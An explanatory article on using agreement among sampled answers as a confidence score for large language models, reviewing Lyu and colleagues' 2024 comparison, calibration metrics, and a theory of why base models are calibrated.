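# Sample consistency as a confidence measure for large language models

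## How confidence is read from repeated answers

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and in ordinary use the software then picks one partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Sample consistency turns this variation into a confidence score. The model answers the same question many times, and the more its final answers agree, the higher the score. For example, confidence is high if 38 of 40 runs end in "72" and low if the 40 answers are spread over a dozen numbers.

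In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024) tested three scores of this kind on nine reasoning datasets and found that the scores had lower calibration error on average than older methods. Counting answers requires only text, so it also works with the many commercial models that return little else.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated when it matches accuracy. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, a system makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, and 80 of them should turn out correct. Formally, for every value p between 0 and 1:

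P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

Nobody can check this at every p with a finite number of answers, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the two averages in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the mean gap, weighted by how many answers fall in the bin:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The result depends somewhat on the bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so ECE figures from different papers do not always compare. Partly for this reason Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, report the Brier score beside it, and Lyu and colleagues make the Brier score their main metric. It needs no bins:

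Brier score = average of (confidence − correctness)², with correctness 1 or 0

Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever its scale. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Halving every confidence score would make well-calibrated scores too low but wouldn't change the AUROC.

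Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right; it gives the other five 0.6, and two of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, each for half the answers, so ECE is 0.15. The Brier score is (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225. Changing only the confidence numbers, and keeping the same ten answers, gives this:

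| Confidence on the two groups of five | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 (their true accuracies) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for all ten answers | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.6 confidence has a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, give the extreme case of a system that guesses at random on two-way choices and always reports 50%. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it got 93.6% right and reported 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was 0.064, which is very good, but its confidence gave no indication of which 6.4%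 of answers were wrong.

The Brier score captures some of this because it combines calibration with discrimination, but it also depends on accuracy. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) note in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that a perfectly calibrated model can still score above zero. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.6 scores 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 0.9 scores 0.09, although it discriminates no better. The Brier score is therefore a fair way to compare two confidence methods on the same set of answers, but a stronger model may score lower only because it makes fewer mistakes.

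### Confidence from a single answer

The rivals of sample consistency all start from one answer and differ in where they look for the confidence.

Logit confidence uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) Lyu and colleagues average the log probability over every token of the output, including the reasoning, and exponentiate the result. They average because a plain product of the probabilities shrinks with length. A chain of 100 tokens at 0.95 each has a joint probability of about 0.006, but its averaged score is 0.95. This measure requires no generation beyond the answer itself, provided the model's owner releases token probabilities.

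Token probabilities are hard to use as a measure of confidence in a claim because they concern its wording. Lin and colleagues point out that if a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability however sure the model is of the claim. In a long chain of reasoning, most tokens also have little bearing on whether the last number is right. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, found that the length-adjusted probabilities of different sampled solutions were so similar that they hardly separated correct solutions from wrong ones. Token probabilities do much better when the answer is a single token. Kadavath and colleagues found their largest models well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options.

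Kadavath and colleagues also introduced P(True), which turns an open question into something like multiple choice. The model proposes an answer, and a second prompt shows it the question and that answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The probability the model assigns to "True" is the confidence. These probabilities were near 50% and poorly calibrated when the prompt had no worked examples, but they improved with 20 examples. Lyu and colleagues changed the wording to "Yes" and "No" because models sometimes failed to produce the required token. They ran the method without examples and with eight, four showing a correct answer and four an incorrect one. Unlike the other methods here, the eight-example version needs a few questions with known answers.

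Verbalized confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems, using its own success rate on each type of problem as the target. Later researchers have mostly asked models for their confidence without training them to give it. Tian and colleagues tried asking for the probability in the same reply as the answer and asking for it afterwards. Lyu and colleagues ask afterwards, either for a percentage or for a phrase between "Almost no chance" and "Almost certain" that they map to a number. Models are usually overconfident when asked this way. Xiong and colleagues found that stated values were mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, says overconfidence is still common and that calibration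 can get worse after reinforcement learning (training by reward).

| Method | Access needed | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit confidence | Probabilities of the tokens written | 1 |
| P(True) | Probability of one token in a second reply | 2 |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only | 1 or 2 |
| Sample consistency | Text only, with random sampling | n, one for each sample |

The last row is the most expensive. Cost grows in proportion to n, although some interfaces return all the samples from one request. Lyu and colleagues paid between $0.61 and $0.99 per question to draw 40 samples from GPT-4 under each of five prompting styles.

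### Sampling and voting

One problem from their prompts can illustrate the procedure. A grove has 15 trees, workers plant more, and afterwards there are 21. The task is to find how many trees they planted.

1. Prompt the model with the question, usually after some worked examples, so that it writes a chain of thought (its reasoning) and then an answer.
2. Sample n outputs. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is, must be above zero, or the outputs will be nearly identical and agreement will mean nothing. Lyu and colleagues use n = 40 and a temperature of 0.4.
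3. Extract the final answer from each output and discard the reasoning. Two chains that reach 6 by different routes count as the same answer.
4. Take the answer that occurs most often, the majority answer, as the model's reply.
5. Compute a confidence score from the counts.

Extracting answers is trivial for numbers but awkward for free text, where "Washington" and "George Washington" should count as one answer. Tian and colleagues needed another language model to judge which answers were equivalent. Wang and colleagues restrict the method to problems whose answers come from a fixed set, but suggest it could extend to open text with a good test of whether two answers agree.

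"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" introduced majority voting over sampled answers as a way to raise accuracy. The method, called self-consistency, relies on the idea that a hard problem usually allows several routes to its one right answer, while faulty reasoning is less likely to reach the same wrong answer repeatedly. This would not hold if every run made the same mistake. With 40 samples, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The paper also briefly reported that the share of samples agreeing with the majority answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and proposed low agreement as a sign that the model does not know the answer.

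The share of sampled responses that give a particular answer estimates the total probability the model assigns to that answer, summed over all the chains of reasoning that could lead to it. The token probabilities of a single chain don't provide this total. *Program-Aided Reasoners (better) Know What They Know* (2023) uses this estimate in place of the token probabilities that OpenAI's closed models did not provide, and notes that it improves with more samples. If the true probability is 0.75, the standard error is about 0.19 with five samples and about 0.07 with forty.

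Early results with agreement as a confidence score were mixed. Si and colleagues compared self-consistency with token probability for a GPT-3 model on factual questions. Self-consistency lowered ECE from 18.9 to 14.3 percentage points on Natural Questions and from 25.0 to 20.7 on HotpotQA, but raised it from 3.8 to 11.9 on TriviaQA. Tian and colleagues measured agreement over ten samples, which they called "label probability", and usually found verbalized confidence better calibrated. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.078 for agreement and 0.024 for a probability stated along with the answer. Xiong and colleagues found that agreement did better than verbalized confidence, mainly on arithmetic. With five samples from GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, agreement reached an AUROC of 92.7 (on a scale of 100), against 54.8 for confidence stated once after a chain of thought. On professional law the gain was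 smaller, from 52.2 to 65.6.

### Agreement, entropy and first-second distance

Agreement depends only on the top answer, so Lyu and colleagues added two formulas that also use the rest of the answer distribution. In these formulas, p₁ is the share of samples that give the majority answer, p₂ is the share that give the runner-up, and so on, and k is the number of distinct answers.

Agreement = p₁

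Entropy-based consistency = 1 − H / log k, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

First-second distance (FSD) = p₁ − p₂

H is the entropy of the sampled answers, a standard measure of spread. It is zero when all samples agree and log k when the k answers are equally common. Dividing it by log k gives a value from 0 to 1, and subtracting that value from 1 makes higher scores mean greater consistency. FSD depends on how often the second most common answer appears, and Lyu and colleagues designed it for questions on which a model's samples are split between two answers.

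If 30 of the 40 samples for the tree problem gave 6, seven gave 36 and three gave 15, agreement would be 0.75, FSD 0.575 and entropy-based consistency 0.35. The same samples would therefore produce very different confidence scores. The formulas don't guarantee that any of these scores is the probability of being right, and only a comparison with actual accuracy can show which scale fits.

In the version of the paper that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two distributions over ten possible answers. In one, the top answer has 50% of the samples, the runner-up 49%, and the other eight share the last 1%. In the other, the top answer again has 50%, and the remaining nine have equal shares of about 5.6%. Agreement is 0.50 for both. The two newer scores do separate them, in opposite directions:

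| Distribution of answers | Agreement | FSD | Entropy-based consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 49%, and 1% spread over eight | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 50%, and nine equal shares | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

FSD is near zero for the close race because the runner-up almost ties. Entropy-based consistency is high for the same race because nearly all the samples fall on two answers out of ten. FSD is based on the guess that a clear lead makes a majority answer trustworthy, and entropy-based consistency on the guess that a short list of candidates does. Using agreement without adjustment is also defensible. If the sampled shares were already calibrated probabilities, the top answer would be right half the time in both distributions, and 0.50 would be the correct confidence for each. FSD and entropy can improve calibration only where the raw shares are miscalibrated.

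When a question has only two possible answers, agreement, entropy-based consistency and FSD give different values but rank questions identically. This follows from the formulas and is not a finding of Lyu and colleagues. It applies to the yes-or-no items of StrategyQA and Sports Understanding, two of the nine datasets. If the majority answer has share p, the runner-up has 1 − p, so agreement is p and FSD is 2p − 1. A vote of 30 to 10 gives 0.75 by agreement, 0.50 by FSD and 0.19 by entropy-based consistency. Majority answers with that vote are right at a single rate, so agreement and FSD cannot both be calibrated unless the vote is unanimous. All three scores rise with p, so they have the same AUROC on these questions, and their Brier scores differ only because of scale. Agreement also cannot fall below 0.50 on these questions, even on a topic where the model is usually wrong.

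The other peculiarity comes from dividing by log k, where k is the number of distinct answers among the samples. If 40 samples split 20 to 20, entropy is at its maximum for two answers and entropy-based consistency is 0. If one of those samples instead gives a third answer, for a split of 20, 19 and 1, the answers are more scattered, but k goes from 2 to 3 and the score rises to about 0.28. This can also happen without a tie: the tree problem's split of 30, 7 and 3 scored 0.35, while the less scattered 30 to 10 scores 0.19. Dividing by the logarithm of the sample size would remove this anomaly but create another, since a 20 to 20 split would then score 0.81. When all 40 samples agree, k is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero, so an implementation has to define the score for this most confident case separately, presumably as 1.

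## What the 2024 comparison tested and found

Lyu and colleagues compared agreement, entropy-based consistency and FSD with logit confidence, P(True) and verbalized confidence on nine datasets with a total of 9,786 test questions.

| Task type | Datasets and number of test questions | What the model has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | ASDiv (2,096), GSM8K (1,319), SVAMP (1,000), MultiArith (600) | A number |
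| Multi-hop question answering | StrategyQA (2,290), Sports Understanding (977), Date Understanding (359) | Yes or no, or a date, after combining several facts |
| Planning | SayCan (103) | A list of actions for a kitchen robot |
| Relational inference | CLUTRR (1,042) | The family relationship between two people in a story |

Each model answered every question in five prompting styles. In standard prompting, the worked examples show only questions and answers. Chain of thought adds reasoning in plain English, and least-to-most prompting splits the problem into smaller questions. In program of thoughts, the model writes code and another program runs it. Faithful chain of thought mixes smaller questions with code. The researchers took 40 samples per style at a temperature of 0.4, which gave 200 outputs per question and almost two million per model. The GPT-4 runs cost about $7,942 and took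 13.8 days, and the GPT-3.5-turbo runs cost about $1,059. OpenAI gave the researchers free access to Codex, its model for writing code.

All the methods scored the same majority answer. For P(True) and verbalized confidence, the model saw the question, that answer and one sampled chain of reasoning that led to it. Logit confidence came from the tokens of such a chain. The Brier scores are therefore comparable within a model, but P(True), verbalized confidence and logit confidence were applied to answers already chosen from 40 samples, and anyone using these methods to save money would avoid drawing that many.

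### Average scores

The preprint and its February 2026 revision cover the same eight models. The AAAI version adds three variants of Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI: the base model, an instruction-tuned one ("it" below), and one with further training on human preferences ("it-rl"). Olmo can process only about 2,000 tokens at once, so its prompts had four worked examples, while those for the other models had six to ten.

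These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Model | Entropy-based consistency | Agreement | FSD | Best rival tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.175 | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.179, P(True) with eight examples |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.205 | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.271, verbalized (phrases) |
| GPT-4 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.154, verbalized (phrases) |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.241 | 0.232 | 0.235 | 0.474, logits |
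| LLaMA-13B | 0.222 | 0.204 | 0.211 | 0.389, logits |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.182 | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.252, logits |
| Mistral-7B | 0.205 | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.324, logits |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 0.220 | 0.216 | 0.215 | 0.384, logits |
| Olmo-7B | 0.240 | 0.202 | 0.223 | 0.514, logits |
| Olmo-7B-it | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.246 | 0.478, logits |
| Olmo-7B-it-rl | 0.253 | 0.268 | 0.259 | 0.523, logits |

All three consistency measures beat the best rival method on all eleven models. The first author's dissertation, *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models* (Lyu, 2024), repeats the results for the first eight models. It marks all of these wins as statistically significant except entropy-based consistency's win on Codex. Agreement does best on Codex and most of the open models, while FSD and entropy-based consistency do best on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

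The ECE results were largely similar. On Codex, agreement had an ECE of 0.117, against 0.151 for P(True) with eight examples. Entropy-based consistency did worse than P(True) there, at 0.169, the only exception to the pattern in these averages. The three consistency measures ranged from 0.193 to 0.205 on GPT-3.5-turbo, where the best verbalized score was 0.275, and from 0.110 to 0.115 on GPT-4, where it was 0.151. On LLaMA-70B, agreement had an ECE of 0.118 and logit confidence had 0.247.

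The large margins on the open models are less impressive because some of the competing methods did so poorly. A system that reports 50% confidence for every answer has a Brier score of 0.25, since it is always off by 0.5. Logit confidence did worse than that on all eight open models, and so did verbalized confidence on GPT-3.5-turbo. On the last Olmo model, the consistency measures were also slightly worse than 0.25.

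The averages also give every dataset equal weight, so the 103 questions in SayCan count as much as the 2,290 in StrategyQA. This matters most for GPT-4, where SayCan and Sports Understanding together account for about nine-tenths of FSD's lead over verbalized phrases. On the other seven datasets, the two methods nearly tie, averaging 0.131 for FSD and 0.136 for the phrases.

### Which methods each model faced

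Only Codex faced every rival:

| Models | Verbalized confidence | P(True) | Logit confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 | Yes | No | No |
| LLaMA, Mistral and Olmo | No | No | Yes |

The researchers tested P(True) on Codex but not on the other models. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did not provide the token probabilities it needs. The open models did, but the researchers cite the computing time, up to 425 GPU hours for the five models in the preprint. P(True) needs only one short extra reply per question, however, which takes much less computing than 40 full samples. It was also the strongest rival on Codex, so its absence from the open models is the biggest gap in the comparison. The best consistency measure beat it by only 0.028 on Codex, whereas agreement beat logits by 0.098 on LLaMA-70B.

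Codex was the only model tested with every method, and OpenAI withdrew it in January 2024. Lyu and colleagues kept its outputs, so others can still recompute the consistency scores, but nobody can ask the model new follow-up questions.

Two choices in how Lyu and colleagues set up the competing measures could also favour consistency. The first is how they computed the logit score. In four of the five prompting styles, it averages over the reasoning or code as well as the answer, so it can stay high even when one bad step makes the answer wrong. LLaMA-7B's logit confidence on GSM8K had a Brier score of 0.713, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.84 between confidence and correctness. The paper does not report a version that uses only the tokens of the final answer.

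The second choice was to give no worked examples for verbalized confidence. The researchers say they left them out because nobody knows the "true" confidence of a single prediction, so there is nothing to put in an example, and because their setting assumes no extra data. But P(True) with eight examples did use questions with known answers, and the examples improved its average score on Codex from 0.188 to 0.179. On CLUTRR the score improved from 0.330 to 0.232, though on Sports Understanding it worsened from 0.103 to 0.200. Examples might also have helped verbalized confidence, at least by showing the model how to use the scale.

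The scale seems to have been a problem. It assigns each phrase a fixed percentage, with "Likely" below "Probably", and a model may not use the words that way. On SayCan, GPT-4's percentages scored 0.481, almost twice as bad as always reporting 50%, while agreement scored 0.065. It seems more likely that the prompt suited the task badly than that GPT-4 could not tell which plans were good.

The comparison also gave the methods unequal amounts of computation. Consistency used 40 samples, while each of the other methods added a single judgement or none. The study therefore doesn't show how well a model would do if it judged its answer many times and averaged the results.

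### Where consistency lost

On the three OpenAI models, the best consistency measure lost to the best rival in four of 27 pairings of model and dataset:

| Model and dataset | Best consistency measure | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, CLUTRR | 0.288 (entropy-based) | 0.232 (P(True), eight examples) |
| GPT-4, CLUTRR | 0.392 (entropy-based) | 0.386 (verbalized phrases) |
| GPT-4, StrategyQA | 0.205 (agreement) | 0.195 (verbalized phrases) |
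| GPT-3.5-turbo, StrategyQA | 0.376 (FSD) | 0.329 (verbalized phrases) |

This count uses the best consistency measure for each comparison, chosen after the results were known. If agreement is chosen in advance instead, it loses to the best rival in eight of the 27 comparisons, including ASDiv on both GPT models. This puts agreement at a disadvantage, because only the rival is now chosen after the fact. On the open models in the preprint, agreement beat logit confidence in all 45 pairings.

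The clearest failure was on CLUTRR, where the worked examples need two or three steps of reasoning about a family but the test questions need up to ten. Agreement had an ECE of 0.454 for GPT-4 and 0.505 for GPT-3.5-turbo, so the share of matching answers typically differed from the accuracy by about 45 to 50 percentage points. Verbalized confidence was hardly better, and on these two models both methods had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would get. The only method to score below 0.25 on any model was P(True) with eight examples, on Codex.

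On StrategyQA with Codex, entropy-based consistency scored 0.353, the worst of the eight methods, and agreement scored 0.213, the best. The two measures rank yes-or-no questions in the same order, so their scores differ because they put confidence on different scales. Agreement's scale worked well for Codex but not for GPT-3.5-turbo, where agreement scored 0.411.

### Comparison with a constant confidence

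None of the rivals was the simplest one possible: a single number, equal to the model's average accuracy, for every answer. If that accuracy is a, the constant's Brier score is

a(1 − a)² + (1 − a)a² = a(1 − a)

The first term is for the right answers and the second is for the wrong ones. Lyu and colleagues did not run this check, so the figures below for the constant are calculated from their accuracy table, using the mean over the five prompting styles.

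| Model | Mean accuracy | Brier score of the constant | Range of the three consistency measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.0% | 0.120 | 0.114 to 0.119 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.9% | 0.193 | 0.205 to 0.221 |
| Codex | 75.2% | 0.186 | 0.151 to 0.175 |
| LLaMA-70B | 72.8% | 0.198 | 0.154 to 0.182 |

Consistency does clearly better than the constant on Codex and LLaMA-70B, barely better on GPT-4, and worse on GPT-3.5-turbo. On the other four models in the preprint, the best consistency measure does better by about 0.02 to 0.05. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the harm from miscalibrated consistency scores outweighed the benefit of separating right answers from wrong ones.

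The accuracy table does not specify whether its figures are for majority answers, which the constant should use, or single answers. Lyu's dissertation allows a partial check because it lists Codex's accuracy both ways. With chain-of-thought prompts, the mean over the nine datasets is 75.9% for single answers (at temperature zero) and 80.6% for majority votes. The calibration paper's figure is 81.3%, which suggests majority votes. With faithful chain of thought, its figure is 83.4%, about halfway between the dissertation's 80.7% for single answers and 85.4% for majority votes, so it is still unclear which kind the table reports. If it reports single answers, the constant would probably do better than shown here. Two more points of accuracy on GPT-4 would bring the constant's score to about 0.105, below all three consistency measures.

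The constant has an unfair advantage, because finding the model's accuracy requires a labeled set of similar questions, while consistency needs no labels. Rescaling the consistency scores with the same labels would probably improve them. Even so, the calculation weakens the case for treating a raw consistency score from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-turbo as a good probability.

### Finding and correcting wrong answers

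Lyu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify wrong answers, using GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on GSM8K and CLUTRR. For each method, they chose a cut-off on 100 development questions, then labelled test answers above it "right" and the rest "wrong". They evaluated these labels with Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong". A label's F1 score combines the share of answers given that label that are labelled correctly with the share of answers that should have the label and receive it. Averaging the two F1 scores means a method cannot score well by labelling every answer "right".

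This is closer to a test of discrimination than the Brier score is, because the cut-off adapts to each method's scale. Consistency did much better than verbalized confidence on GSM8K. Its Macro-F1 was more than double according to the paper, and at least 17 percentage points higher according to the dissertation. The advantage was smaller on CLUTRR, where only entropy-based consistency beat the best verbalized method for GPT-3.5-turbo, and only slightly. The GSM8K result is good evidence that agreement among samples carries information that a constant score lacks, though it covers only two models and one cut-off per method.

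In a second experiment, the researchers replaced a model's least certain answers with the correct ones and measured the new accuracy. They replaced as many answers as the model had gotten wrong. For example, if a model got 800 of 1,000 questions right, they would replace its 200 least certain answers. If 120 of those were wrong, accuracy would rise from 80% to 92%. Replacing 200 answers at random would fix about 40 errors and raise accuracy to 84%, so a gain alone doesn't show that a method works, and the methods have to be compared with each other. Consistency produced the largest gains.

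The resulting accuracy is an upper bound on what a model could achieve by correcting the same answers itself, because every replacement is right and a correct answer flagged by mistake stays correct. A real model may fail to fix an error or may change a correct answer to a wrong one. The experiment also uses the true error rate to decide how many answers to replace, which a user would not know. In the AAAI version, the researchers defend the design by citing earlier work which found that spotting errors is the main bottleneck and that models can correct errors once they have spotted them.

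In the dissertation, Lyu tested the realistic version on GSM8K, with the models writing their own critiques and corrections. Consistency still helped them spot errors, but final accuracy fell for GPT-3.5-turbo and hardly changed for GPT-4, whichever confidence method was used to choose the answers to correct. A separate analysis of 159 problems that Codex got wrong in all four prompting styles tested suggests why. Even when told that its answer was wrong, Codex explained the mistake acceptably only about 15% to 18% of the time.

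## When agreement tracks correctness: theory and controlled variations

An answer with 70% of the votes is not necessarily right 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose a theory of when vote share should match accuracy. They argue that pretraining calibrates agreement as a side effect, provided the model can predict its own answers before it starts writing.

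Semantic confidence is agreement computed on answers grouped by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer. It is the share of sampled outputs that fall in the largest group. A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches its accuracy.

### The argument from training loss

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model has 70% agreement on some set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Someone could improve it by lowering the probability of every wording of its top answer until the total is 60%, and scaling up everything else to match. The part of the loss that depends on which answer is right would change as follows:

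Before: −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

After: −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

The loss falls although the model has learned no new facts. If training could easily find this adjustment, it should already have done so, and the model would not have been miscalibrated.

The full argument has three steps, and only the first has a complete proof.

1. **Calibration is the same as having no such adjustment left.** Let c be the model's agreement on a question. The permitted adjustments multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by a factor e^τ(c), which depends only on c, and then rescale. In the example the factor is about 0.64. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this form lowers its loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a small calibration error corresponds to a small possible gain.
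2. **Pretraining uses up the easy adjustments.** This is an assumption. An earlier theorem supports it in part: if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves little to gain from them. Nobody has proved the corresponding statement for real language models.
3. **The adjustment is easy if the model can predict its own answers.** A language model cannot change the probability of "Paris" all at once, because it writes one token at a time. It has to change the probability of each token according to where that token is likely to lead:

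new token probability ∝ old token probability × (1 + (e^τ(c) − 1) × g)

Here g is the probability that an answer continuing from this token will be the top answer. If a token never leads to the top answer, g = 0 and its weight doesn't change; if it always does, g = 1 and its weight is multiplied by the full factor. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute this adjustment from g and c. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but not that a model will learn it in training.

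Together the steps suggest that a base model will be calibrated on a type of question if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed, even if it doesn't know which answer is right. The questions must also resemble the training data, so the researchers would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### Three predictions and their tests

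The theory predicts that base models are usually calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or preference tuning, since these don't minimise cross-entropy loss. It also gives no reason to expect calibration with chain of thought on hard problems, because the model usually can't predict its final answer before reasoning.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two maths datasets (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each prompt had five worked examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, in maths only, a chain of thought. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 and measured calibration with a smoothed form of ECE.

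Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. The results for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show the pattern (lower is better):

| Model and version | Short answer | Full sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, base | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
| 8B, base | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| 14B, base | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |
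| 4B, post-trained | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8B, post-trained | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14B, post-trained | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

Chain of thought raised the base models' error roughly tenfold but lowered the post-trained models' error. The values near 0.95 mean that those models gave almost unanimous answers that were almost all wrong. These values are so extreme that the short-answer format may be partly responsible.

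Post-trained models were typically overconfident, as one would expect from training that rewards the single best answer, while base models with chain of thought were underconfident. On GSM8K, the base models' majority answer was almost always right but often won with a modest share of the votes.

Comparing three related models helps isolate the effect of the training method. Nakkiran and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned on example instructions, and a third version trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two, both trained with cross-entropy loss, were better calibrated. This fits the theory, though the comparison covers only one family of models. The abstract of the 2026 conference version attributes miscalibration to "instruction-tuning procedures"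 in general, where the 2025 version attributed it to reinforcement learning.

The most direct test of the mechanism used five Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K. The researchers added a small set of trainable weights to each model and trained it to predict its own final answer without reasoning first. They then measured how far these predictions were from the model's real distribution of answers. Where the predictions were accurate, the model was also well calibrated. The cases with large prediction errors and poor calibration were those with chain of thought, plus the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. There are only 15 points, and many differ mainly in whether the model reasoned first, so some other effect of reasoning could explain the correlation.

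### Sampling temperature

The theory applies at temperature 1, where the software samples from the probabilities learned in training, but Lyu and colleagues sampled at 0.4. A temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so 0.4 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. If a one-token answer has probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at temperature 1, they become about 72%, 20% and 7% at 0.4. If the model was calibrated at temperature 1, the top answer would now have about 72% agreement but still be right only half the time.

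*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) measures the effect of temperature on a model answering forecasting questions. The average consistency of its answers fell from 66% at temperature 0.2 to 30% at 2.0, while the accuracy of single answers stayed at about 37% up to a temperature of roughly 1.6. Changing the temperature can therefore make the same model look overconfident or underconfident without changing how often it is right.

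One remedy is to tune the temperature on questions with known answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that the usual fixed temperatures give miscalibrated confidence scores that separate correct answers from incorrect ones poorly, and recommends optimising a single temperature instead. Lyu and colleagues used only one temperature, which they list as a limitation, so it is unclear how much their ranking of agreement, FSD and entropy depends on that choice.

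### Tuning and model size

The results of Lyu and colleagues fit the theory that tuning after pretraining harms calibration. Agreement's Brier score worsened from 0.183 for Mistral-7B to 0.216 for its instruction-tuned version, and from 0.202 to 0.239 for the corresponding Olmo models. Preference tuning with DPO then raised Olmo's score to 0.268. Lyu and colleagues report that DPO worsened calibration or left it unchanged, depending on the prompting style.

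Part of the increase in agreement's Brier score is due to lower accuracy. Mistral's mean accuracy over the five prompting styles fell from 64.6% to 58.1% with instruction tuning. Always using the mean accuracy as the confidence would have raised the Brier score from 0.229 to 0.243, a little under half the increase for agreement. But agreement's ECE also rose, from 0.144 to 0.174. The rise came from multi-hop questions (0.120 to 0.191) and the family relationships in CLUTRR (0.295 to 0.402). ECE hardly changed on math problems, and it fell from 0.194 to 0.155 on planning.

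The Mistral result also fits poorly with a simple reading of the theory. Lyu and colleagues class Mistral-7B-instruct as instruction-tuned without preference training, and fine-tuning on example answers normally uses cross-entropy loss. The theory would allow such a model to stay calibrated on questions like those in its fine-tuning data. The nine reasoning datasets may be too different from that data, or the low temperature may have exaggerated a small calibration error.

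In the 2024 comparison, agreement's Brier score improved with each increase in LLaMA's size, and its ECE fell from 0.179 for LLaMA-7B to 0.153 for LLaMA-13B and 0.118 for LLaMA-70B. Nakkiran and colleagues, by contrast, found no relation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered directly.

These findings can both be right. An overconfident model's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 100% minus that accuracy, so a more accurate model has less room to be overconfident. This doesn't help models that are already calibrated. Sampling at temperature 0.4 tends to make models overconfident, so ECE would improve with size even if larger models were no better calibrated at temperature 1. The ECE gains were also uneven. On CLUTRR, agreement's ECE fell only from 0.359 for the smallest LLaMA to 0.333 for the largest.

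### Number of samples

Lyu and colleagues tested smaller sample sizes with GPT-3.5-turbo and chain-of-thought prompts on four datasets. On three, the Brier score dropped sharply over the first few samples and levelled off at 15 to 20. Three to five samples gave much of the benefit. The researchers suggest that SayCan, the robot planning dataset, may have been the exception because it is easy.

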